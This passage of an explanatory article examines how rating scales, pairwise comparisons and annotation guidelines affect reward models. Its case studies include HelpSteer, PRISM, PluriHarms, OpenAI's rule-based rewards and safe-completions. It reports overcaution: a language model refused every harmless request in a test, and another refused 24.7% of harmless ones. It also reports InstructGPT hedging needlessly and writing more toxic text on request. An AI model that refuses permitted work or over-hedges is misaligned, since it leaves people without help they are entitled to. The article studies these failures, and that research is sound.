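Suppose every annotator gives both A and B a 4, the highest rating, although most would prefer A if asked to compare them. Let m be the average of the two rewards that a regression model predicts, and let g be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The mean squared error is

½[(r_A − 4)² + (r_B − 4)²] = (m − 4)² + g²/4

This is lowest when m is 4 and g is 0, so the ratings train the model to score the two responses equally. If the model has learned from other prompts to predict 4.3 for A and 3.7 for B, training on this pair moves both predictions toward 4.

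Annotators can distinguish the same responses by comparing them in pairs. If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. However good B is, an annotator can still prefer a better response. This matters most late in training, when a language model mainly has to choose among good responses.

Disagreement among raters can preserve some of the difference. If one in five annotators gives B a 3 and the rest give it a 4, its average rating is 3.8, and a regression model learns a gap of 0.2. But keeping only the three closest ratings removes a single 3 alongside three 4s.

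In HelpSteer2, the ceiling affects coherence more than helpfulness. Helpfulness ratings averaged 2.87, which leaves room for higher scores. Coherence ratings averaged 3.64, up from 3.30 in the original HelpSteer, whose responses came from a weaker model. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to most responses now being coherent. A scale can therefore stop separating responses as models improve, even if its wording stays the same.

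The 45.5% figure covers equally rated pairs from every level of the scale. It shows that comparisons can separate responses with the same rating, but not how often they do so at the top of the scale.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't record whether the responses are good. One example prompt in the HelpSteer2 guideline asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The two responses are 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., but the correct answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Low ratings would teach a regression model that both responses are bad. An annotator comparing them should choose "Neither response is valid", but the researchers discard such verdicts, so a Bradley-Terry model learns nothing from the pair.

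Less extreme cases stay in the data, but their labels no longer show how good each response is. An annotator might choose "slightly better" both for a pair rated 4 and 3 and for a pair rated 2 and 1. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons gave RewardBench responses rewards between −33.5 and 2.7. A response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the winner or the loser of its pair. A regression model's predictions usually stay between 0 and 4 and mean the same thing as the ratings on that scale, so a developer can discard every response predicted to fall below "mostly helpful".

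### Reward models trained on each format

The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of data, starting each time from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 92.7% | 83.5% |
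| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on ratings converted into pairs | 92.9% | 84.2% |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally useful, as long as the loss for comparisons accounted for preference strength. Further training on real comparisons improved the regression model by 0.7 points, but further training on pairs derived from the ratings did not (last two rows). The extra training step alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, which suggests that the comparisons contain information the ratings lack.

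The results don't show that a ceiling limited the regression model. If it had, this model should have done worse than the others on Chat-Hard, but it beat both models trained only on comparisons. It also had more data, with about 20,000 rated responses against 6,766 pairs, because filtering had removed many comparisons. Differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The researchers reported each model's saved version with the highest RewardBench score, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

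These figures are now mainly of historical interest. A further refined version of the combined model scored 94.1% and led the RewardBench leaderboard on October 1, 2024. By May 2025, the best models exceeded 95%, and Wang and colleagues considered the benchmark no longer relevant. The benchmark also contained unintended clues. In math problems, for example, the final answer had a different format in correct responses than in incorrect ones.

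HelpSteer3 replaced RewardBench with RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which test whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the incorrect response is longer or has more formatting. The model that had scored 94.1% on RewardBench scored 70.7% on RM-Bench overall and 48.0% on the hard part, slightly worse than guessing. The matched comparison therefore shows which label format produced better scores on RewardBench, but not which one made reward models less sensitive to length and formatting.

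### A guideline for code

HelpSteer3 has over 40,000 comparisons, including sets for science, code and languages other than English. Under the guideline, annotators also had to consider whether a code response had enough comments and followed an established coding style.

A reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored 94.0% on the easy part of RM-Bench, where the correct response is also longer or has more formatting. This was the highest score of any model in the study, but the same model scored 52.2% on the hard part. It also scored only 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, compared with 66.7% for a model trained only on the science comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that the guideline caused this, because the benchmarks count only whether code is correct. Researchers have rarely linked a specific instruction to a reward model's behaviour. But nobody collected labels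 for the same code without that instruction, so the prompts and responses could also explain the result.

The sets also differed in how strongly annotators expressed their preferences. Labels in the general, science and code sets clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those in the multilingual set and HelpSteer2 clustered around a tie. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three sets, and another company, Translated, did so for the multilingual set. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier.

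Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also supplied HelpSteer2's annotators, and the code prompts came from the same older collection. Whatever the cause, subjects whose annotators use stronger labels have more influence on the reward model, because the scaled loss weights a "better" comparison twice as heavily as a "slightly better" one.

### When different people rate and compare

HelpSteer2's annotators rated and compared responses in one sitting. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, gave the two tasks to separate groups of 13 crowdworkers. One group rated 1,000 responses on a scale of 1 to 7, and the other compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which response in each pair had the higher score.

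Single ratings and direct comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, which is the figure for GPT-3.5 in its tables.) The higher-rated response lost the comparison in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Two thirds of the pairs with equal ratings had a winner when people compared them directly.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences between annotators. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among annotators who made comparisons, they gave half credit if only one of two labels was a tie. By that measure, agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7%. The same measure gives about 63% agreement between the two formats, so changing the format seems to have produced little more disagreement than changing the annotator.

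The results for GPT-3.5 are better evidence that format has an effect, because the same model did both tasks. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed for 58% of pairs, although only 9% were reversals. The researchers also collected ratings with both responses shown side by side. These disagreed with the ratings of single responses for 58% of 500 pairs, so seeing the other response may change the rating. HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses when they rated them, so their ratings may already be partly comparative.

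The ratings were also concentrated near the top of the scale. About 80% of responses scored above 4, and many received a 7, even though the guideline reserved that score for cases where "you cannot think of a way to make it better". The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a weak model by later standards. Raters therefore don't always use the top score sparingly, even when its label is demanding, although the study didn't test a milder label for comparison.

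Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People judged these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When they compared responses directly, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When they rated responses singly, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3.

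The researchers conclude that an evaluation favours the model trained with the same format. The evidence for this is one-sided, since a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be chance. Another possible explanation is that the ratings are crowded together. If the reward model trained on comparisons picks better responses from among the good ones, people who compare two responses directly can notice the improvement, but people who rate each one singly may give both a 6.

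## PRISM and PluriHarms: ratings on 100-point scales

A longer scale should let raters separate good answers that would get the same high score on a shorter one. Someone who gives two good answers a 6 out of 7 could give them 84 and 91 out of 100. But the extra points help only if the same person would give similar scores on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence of this in two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms, and concluded that many ratings may not reflect preferences at all.

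### What the annotators saw

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes conversations between people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The conversation then continued with the top-scoring model, which gave two responses at a time.

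Kirk and colleagues wanted people's own opinions, so they gave participants no guideline on what makes a response good. The on-screen instructions read, "There are no right or wrong answers. Use your subjective judgement." The researchers preferred scores because a developer can turn scores into comparisons but not the reverse. They accept that scoring is harder than comparing, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

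*PluriHarms* contains ratings of prompts instead of responses. To collect them, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to imagine that an AI assistant answered each of 150 prompts helpfully and accurately, and to rate the potential harm from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. For ratings in between, annotators followed their own values. They could presumably see the numbers on the scale, because attention checks required a rating in a certain range, such as 40 to 60.

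Most PluriHarms prompts are borderline by design. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and Li and colleagues aimed to take 84% of the final set from the middle five levels. Annotators agreed well on a few clear-cut prompts added as a check, giving the harmful ones an average rating of 92 and the benign ones an average of 7.

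### How often the scores differed

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looked for pairs of items with similar embeddings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

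The PRISM figure is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cut-off, with 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the lower share because the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by more than 60 points on average. Of those 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, so in about half of them the annotator scored two different texts and may have had a reason to prefer one.

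The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged that three of the prompt pairs made equivalent requests and that the other four differed in harm. For example, two prompts ask what a school records about its pupils, but one asks for more personal details. Annotators who scored that one 20 points higher rated the prompts as the researcher expected, but their ratings still count towards the 35.7% that are inconsistent. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs are of this kind.

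The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. On these, 29% of annotators gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 17% more than 30 points apart.

| What both prompts ask | Average scores | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

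One annotator gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The pair's averages also differ by 15 points, so annotators as a group seem to have found the first version worse. It mentions raising reactivity rapidly and ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximizing power output. Either the wording influenced the annotators or the requests aren't quite equivalent. Individual scores for the app prompts varied almost as much, but the differences cancelled out in the average.

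### Four explanations for a changed score

The most direct evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same message. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | What they think happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no opinion but had to give a score | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
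| Constructed preference | The person formed an opinion on the spot, from whatever came to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | A response that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person had a real opinion that was not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

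The first category goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their later answers, as though many had no opinion to report. The second comes from research on decisions, which found that people may choose one option yet give a higher number to the one they rejected. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, fix whatever causes artifacts, and train on the rest.

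It is much harder to tell which category a rating belongs to. The researchers decided by reading the exchanges. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They then cite the close link between content and category as support for the scheme, but they had used content to help assign the categories. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

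The mix of cases also fits the paper's main argument poorly. Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about judgements that involve values, but only 4 of the 44 cases involve them. Another 26 are generic exchanges or factual questions, and it matters little if a reward model can't learn which of two greetings is better.

Some people may also have had reasons to change their scores. Participants saw each response next to others, and a plain greeting looks better beside a rambling reply than beside a warmer greeting. In later turns, the two responses shown together came from the same model, and for a message like "Thank you" they could be identical. Some of the 44 cases may therefore come from a single screen, where a participant saw no difference between the responses but moved one slider carelessly.

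### When a consistent annotator measures something else

Consistency tests also don't detect when annotators interpret "helpful" differently. Psychologists call this problem measurement non-invariance, which means the same question doesn't measure the same quality for everyone.

Suppose a user has just lost a job. Response A explains how to claim unemployment benefits, and response B is sympathetic but contains no practical advice. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative gives A 80 and B 40, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive gives A 40 and B 80. Each might give the same scores again a week later. But both responses average 60, so a regression reward model trained on these scores learns that they are equally helpful, which neither annotator believes. If three quarters of the annotators read "helpful" as informative, the averages become 70 and 50, and the model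 learns to reward information over sympathy. This preference depends on how many annotators hold each reading, even if they all agree that A is more informative and B more supportive.

The remedy depends on why the annotators disagree. If they understand the question the same way but want different things from an assistant, a developer might train a separate reward for each group. If they read "helpful" differently, the guideline needs to define the word. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or checking whether groups that otherwise judge alike score particular items differently. They did neither for PRISM or PluriHarms, so their case that annotators interpret the criteria differently rests on psychology and on the example of "helpful".

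### Steady raters and strict raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They also found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. If inconsistent annotators also give lower harm ratings, their errors don't cancel out.

However, "inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

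inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance of a random set of the same size

where the random sets come from the same annotator's scores. Prompts on one theme aren't repeats of one another, and Li and colleagues deliberately made them vary in harm. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can therefore get a high ratio.

Suppose two annotators rate ten prompts, five about weapons and five harmless. A strict annotator gives all the weapons prompts 90 and the rest 10. A lenient annotator gives 90 to the two worst weapons prompts and 10 to everything else. The strict annotator's scores don't vary within the weapons theme, so their ratio is 0. The lenient annotator's ratio is about 1.7. Their average scores are 50 and 26. Both might give exactly the same scores if they rated the prompts again, yet the lenient one looks unstable. The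 13.2-point gap could arise in the same way, without any annotator being unsure of their ratings.

The ratio varied far more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008), and almost nothing about the annotators predicted it, as one would expect if the ratio mostly reflects how much the prompts within a theme differ.

The 18.6% figure also has problems. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the steadier half of the annotators reached a different verdict from panels of all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Panels from the other half differed on 11 prompts. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 prompts, comes close to 18.6%. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably also have flipped some verdicts, because so many of the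 prompts are borderline.

### Whether averaging is enough

Critics of the paper could reply that averaging reduces such noise. If one person's scores for the same item have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five people's scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the average of 100 people's scores has one of 1.5. In PRISM, usually only one person rates a given response, so the averaging has to happen across similar conversations when the reward model is trained.

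Turning scores into comparisons also helps because it removes any shift shared by every response on the screen, such as a participant in a bad mood scoring them all 20 points lower. That shift would still appear as a change in a test of consistency across days.

More elaborate models can estimate how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues object that these models treat having no opinion and having an opinion that depends on context as different amounts of the same noise. They also argue that noise models handle errors badly when they are biased towards leniency. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because their evidence for that bias comes from the inconsistency ratio. Non-invariance is a harder problem, since a model that allows for careless annotators still assumes that everyone is judging the same quality.

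Li and colleagues provide evidence that the ratings contain more than noise. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 100 of one person's harm ratings and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it saw the average ratings of all annotators instead. If people had scored at random, their own ratings would not have helped. But the improvement could come from lasting habits in using the scale as well as from values, because the examples also show whether a person rates strictly or often uses the end points.

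Neither study trained a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing or downweighting inconsistent annotators would improve such a model.

### What the unlabeled middle may contribute

Neither scale had labels between its endpoints. Someone who considers a prompt fairly harmful has to decide whether that means 55 or 75, and may decide differently the next time. In the survey experiments, labeling every point reduced contradictory answers on five- and seven-point scales. A 100-point scale with labels only at the ends has many more unlabeled points, so some of the spread in ratings may come from the scale rather than from raters who have no opinion or change their minds. This is a hypothesis, because neither dataset varied the labels.

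A rough calculation suggests that imprecise placement could account for many of the moderate differences but few of the large ones. Suppose an annotator can distinguish only three levels of harm, each covering a third of the scale, and picks a random point within the right level. Two scores for the same level will then differ by at least 15 points in 30% of cases, close to the 29% for the equivalent prompts. But they will differ by more than 30 points in only 1% of cases, whereas 17% of annotators gave scores that far apart.

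Larger differences could arise if people are unsure what a score means. Without a label, 50 might mean "moderately harmful" for one prompt and "I can't tell" for the next. On PRISM's slider, someone might give a standard greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is unimpressive. This would explain two of the three scores for "Hello" even if the person had an opinion, but it can't explain the 10. Extreme response style may also contribute, since someone who mostly uses the ends of the scale can move a score by nearly 100 points after a small change of mind.

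PluriHarms gave examples only for 0 and 100, but examples could also define the middle of a scale. In *A Collection of Pragmatic-Similarity Judgments over Spoken Dialog Utterances* (2024), judges used a slider with words only at the ends to rate how similar two snippets of speech were. They first heard examples of both extremes and of a middle level, and they compared and discussed their first ten ratings. Researchers can also ask people how they understand the points between the ends. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) describes a survey in which respondents moved the points of a 0–10 life-satisfaction scale along a line to show how far apart they seemed.

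A direct test would randomly assign annotators to a scale with words only at its ends or to one that also has descriptions at 25, 50 and 75, and would repeat some items for each person. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If the descriptions brought the repeated scores closer together, some of the inconsistency that looks like a lack of a stable preference would be due to missing labels on the scale. The descriptions might also make everyone choose 25, 50 or 75, which would make the scores look consistent but lose the finer distinctions that a 100-point scale is meant to record. Training reward models on each set of ratings could show which effect matters more.

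## OpenAI's safety labelling: what the instructions left out

Unlike PRISM, which collected personal opinions, OpenAI wants annotators to apply its own policy, so it writes detailed instructions. Annotators have to fill in whatever the instructions leave out. The company's research papers describe several such gaps, one of which led to a language model that refused every harmless request in a test.

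### One priority for training, another for testing

InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, considering how helpful, truthful and harmless each response was. These qualities can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something harmful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that annotators prioritised helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

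The researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. But training for them would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and how often it should refuse depends on the application. They also worried that the model would start refusing innocuous requests.

The reward model therefore learned one set of priorities, and people tested the language model against another. If a user asks for an advertisement for a herbal cure that doesn't work, labellers following the training priority should prefer a persuasive advertisement to one that says the cure is useless, while those following the evaluation priority should usually prefer the honest one. Much as the training priority would suggest, the finished model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and when asked for toxic text it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3, the model it started from. But the researchers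 didn't train a second reward model with the priorities reversed, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the instructions.

The evaluation instructions also had an exception allowing annotators to favour a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. Annotators had to decide for themselves what counted as "much" and "slightly".

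OpenAI also told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one doesn't know, but set no limit on it. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led annotators to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. They didn't test this by changing the instruction and retraining, but they called for more study of how instructions affect labels and models.

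Asking annotators whether the instructions are clear probably won't reveal such gaps. All 19 who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey agreed that they were.

### Gaps that annotators filled

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had annotators rank replies to users who had brought up self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The researchers warn that when instructions are underspecified, annotators may fall back on personal biases, and the model may become overcautious or judgmental.

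Under the rules that Mu and colleagues wrote for their own method, an ideal reply about self-harm provides no resources, such as web links. This rules out the American hotline number, but a reply with the right number for the user's country would apparently lose credit too.

In the worst failure, the language model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. This could happen even if every rating was correct. The annotators had labelled similar prompts for several months and knew the policy well. For each prompt, they generated four responses and rated them from 1 to 7. OpenAI asked for diverse responses but didn't specify how often the four responses to a harmless prompt should include a refusal, and only about a third of these sets did. Harmless prompts and prompts that called for a firm refusal were equally common, so refusals served as good examples three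 times as often as bad ones.

If a reward model used only whether a response was a refusal, refusals would win three comparisons for every one they lost. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss would then give refusals a reward advantage of log 3, or about 1.10. OpenAI's reward model had a weaker bias, but on harmless requests it gave refusals almost the same average reward as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training data.

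The researchers fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal. After retraining, the new model no longer refused everything. This evidence covers each step from the instructions to the labels, the reward model and the language model, but the link to the instructions is still an inference because the researchers repaired the data by hand instead of collecting it again under better instructions. Agreement statistics would not have exposed the gap, since the ratings could all have been correct.

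### A seven-point scale for refusals

Mu and colleagues give a simplified version of the rating rule for requests that a model should refuse. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help scores 7. Annotators deduct one point for each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, and give a 1 to any response with disallowed content. Here is how the rule would apply to four replies to a request for malicious code.

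| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Apologises briefly and declines | 7 |
| Does the same, but criticises the user's morals | 6 |
| Declines at length, insults the user and cites company policy | 4 |
| Apologises, then supplies the code | 1 |

Under this rule, insulting the user carries no greater penalty than mentioning a policy. The researchers evidently consider insults worse, because elsewhere in the paper they class them as "unacceptable" and references to policy only as "undesired".

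The score also depends on how finely the guideline divides the faults. The same lecture scores 6 if it counts as one fault (preachiness) and 4 if it counts as three (judgmental language, excessive length and a reference to policy). A refusal with six small faults would score 1, the same as working malicious code. All disallowed content scores 1, so the scale can't distinguish a vague hint from a complete program. It loses information at the bottom, as a helpfulness scale does at the top.

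OpenAI then converted the ratings into comparisons to train the reward model. The four replies form six pairs, and in each pair the reply with the higher score is marked as preferred. This keeps the order of the replies but discards the distances between their scores. The first reply scores one point higher than the second, and the third scores three points higher than the fourth, but the plain Bradley-Terry loss treats both differences the same way. If a model were trained only on these six comparisons, the loss would not push it to make one gap larger than the other.

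Disagreement among annotators usually preserves some information about how much better one response is than another, but a precise rule removes that disagreement. If everyone applies the rule correctly, a polite refusal always beats a judgmental one, just as any refusal always beats malicious code. A developer who discards the scores therefore loses more information when the guideline is clearer.

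The distances matter when the developer adds a safety reward to a helpfulness reward. Suppose the helpfulness reward is 2 points higher for the reply with the code than for the rude refusal. If the safety reward is 1 point higher for the refusal, the reply with the code gets the higher total, but if it is 3 points higher, the refusal does.

### Yes-or-no propositions with fitted weights

As an alternative, Mu and colleagues split the guideline into 21 propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses language that is insulting". A language model, called the grader, estimates the probability that each one is true. Rules then combine the propositions into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The total reward is

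R = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is the probability of a proposition or class, and each w is its weight. This approach resembles the weighted checklists that developers now use as rewards for many other tasks.

To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies of deliberately different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They ranked the replies by the rules, then chose the weights that minimise the average of

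loss = max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

over all pairs. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1 point. If the helpfulness reward is 2.5 for the malicious code and 0.5 for a polite refusal, the loss starts at 3, so the propositions have to shift the difference by 3 points in the refusal's favour. If the helpfulness reward already puts the polite refusal 0.4 points above a judgmental one, the propositions need to add only 0.6.

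Different faults can now carry different penalties. The weights are fitted to a ranking, as the reward model trained on comparisons was, and they mainly correct the helpfulness reward's mistakes. They therefore don't measure how serious each fault is, and a serious fault that the helpfulness reward already penalises may get a small weight.

The researchers also set the weights by hand, with evenly spaced values from 1 for "ideal" to −1 for "disallowed", and then multiplied them by ten. Both sets rank the classes in the same order, but the language models trained with them behaved differently.

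| Weights | Refusals in the ideal style | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Set by hand, ten times larger | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Fitted | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

(The paper's appendix seems to have the headings of the last two columns swapped, judging by its text and other results.)

Wording still matters in this method, because the grader reads a written prompt for each proposition. The researchers revised these prompts by checking the grader against 518 responses they had labelled by hand. The largest grader averaged 94% accuracy and the smallest 44%. Researchers can apply a corrected prompt to all the data at once, whereas correcting a guideline for human annotators may mean collecting labels again.

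OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The method is harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay, which don't break down easily into clear rules.

### What the F1 score compares

The paper's main result is an F1 score of 97.1% for the rule-based model, against 91.7% for a model trained on human safety ratings. F1 often measures how well a classifier finds the right items, but here it combines safety and usefulness:

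F1 = 2SU / (S + U)

S is the share of responses without disallowed content, and U is the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | S | U | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

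The human ratings made the model safer but also so cautious that its F1 score fell below that of the model trained without safety data. These results came after the researchers had added the missing refusals.

F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, much as the seven-point rule treats all faults alike. Compared with the model trained on human ratings, the rule-based model's refusal rate on harmless requests was 12.3 percentage points lower, but it produced disallowed content 2.7 points more often. If both kinds of request are equally common and a disallowed answer is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model trained on human ratings is better. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the rule-based model produced unsafe content in 4.0% of responses and the other model in 0.2%.

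The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because much else differed between the two models:

- A language model checked the propositions, while people gave overall ratings.
- The rule-based reward acted directly on the language model, while the human ratings first had to train a reward model.
- Before that stage, one model learned to imitate synthetic replies and the other learned from replies that annotators had chosen or written.
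- An automatic classifier decided which prompts the rule-based model should refuse, and people decided for the other. They agreed on about 85% of the prompts that the classifier considered harmless.

The synthetic replies account for a large part of the gain. In tests with smaller models, F1 was 89.9% with helpfulness data only, 92.3% after adding the synthetic replies, and 94.1% with the rule-based reward as well. The rules also helped select those replies, so the rules' influence isn't limited to the reward.

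A cleaner experiment kept the reward model trained on human ratings and added the rule-based reward to it. The language model then refused 8.3% of harmless requests, down from 24.7%. Explicit rules can therefore correct a reward model trained on faulty labels. The experiment did not test whether better instructions would have produced better labels.

### Training on the policy itself

OpenAI has since moved towards giving the written policy to the model. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that earlier methods used safety specifications only to produce labels, so models had to work out the policy from examples. In the new method, a reasoning model receives the relevant part of the policy with each prompt and writes out its reasoning before it answers. A reward model that also has the policy then filters the results. The developers remove the policy text from the prompts and train the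 model on what remains, so it learns to recall the policy and reason about it unaided. The same reward model provides the reward in a final round of training.

Others have adapted this method. *STAR-1* (2025) paired about 41,000 requests with policies for eight safety categories and had the model DeepSeek-R1 reason about them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger model's reasoning to train a weaker one. In both cases, a model interprets the policy instead of annotators. If the policy doesn't mention that users live in different countries, the model has to account for this without instructions.

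The policy can also change. Under the 2024 rules, a firm refusal had to be brief and was marked down for offering other useful information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, graded helpfulness on a four-point rubric, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with concrete, appropriate alternatives scores 3. Labels collected under the 2024 rules would teach a reward model to prefer the reply that scores lower on the 2025 rubric. Mu and colleagues had already seen a model trained with outdated safety labels refuse too many harmless requests.

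The new training method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score falls gradually with the severity of a violation, so a vague hint can now score higher than complete instructions. The helpfulness score gives credit for useful alternatives and well-explained refusals. Suppose a bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1 and one with good alternatives has 0.6. Both are fully safe, so their rewards equal their helpfulness scores. A detailed answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, less than the better refusal. But if the reward model rates the violation as milder, with a safety score of 0.7, the detailed answer gets the higher reward. The boundary between a mild and a serious violation now matters more than the boundary between refusing and complying.

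Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in models otherwise trained alike. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on the four-point rubric, partly because the rubric gives bare refusals the lowest score. The human evaluation is more convincing, since the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, and 87% of the old model's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

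OpenAI has also changed how the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, deals with gaps in its instructions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the 2025 version as covering every reason for which a model should refuse a request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, stresses that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The update organises the guidance around five values and, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes, drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

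Examples matter more when there are fewer detailed rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Annotators would have the same trouble with a guideline whose only examples were a perfect refusal, rated 7, and a complete set of dangerous instructions, rated 1. They wouldn't know how to rate a reply that is helpful but slightly risky.

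## Skywork-Reward-V2 and AIR: adding guidelines and retraining

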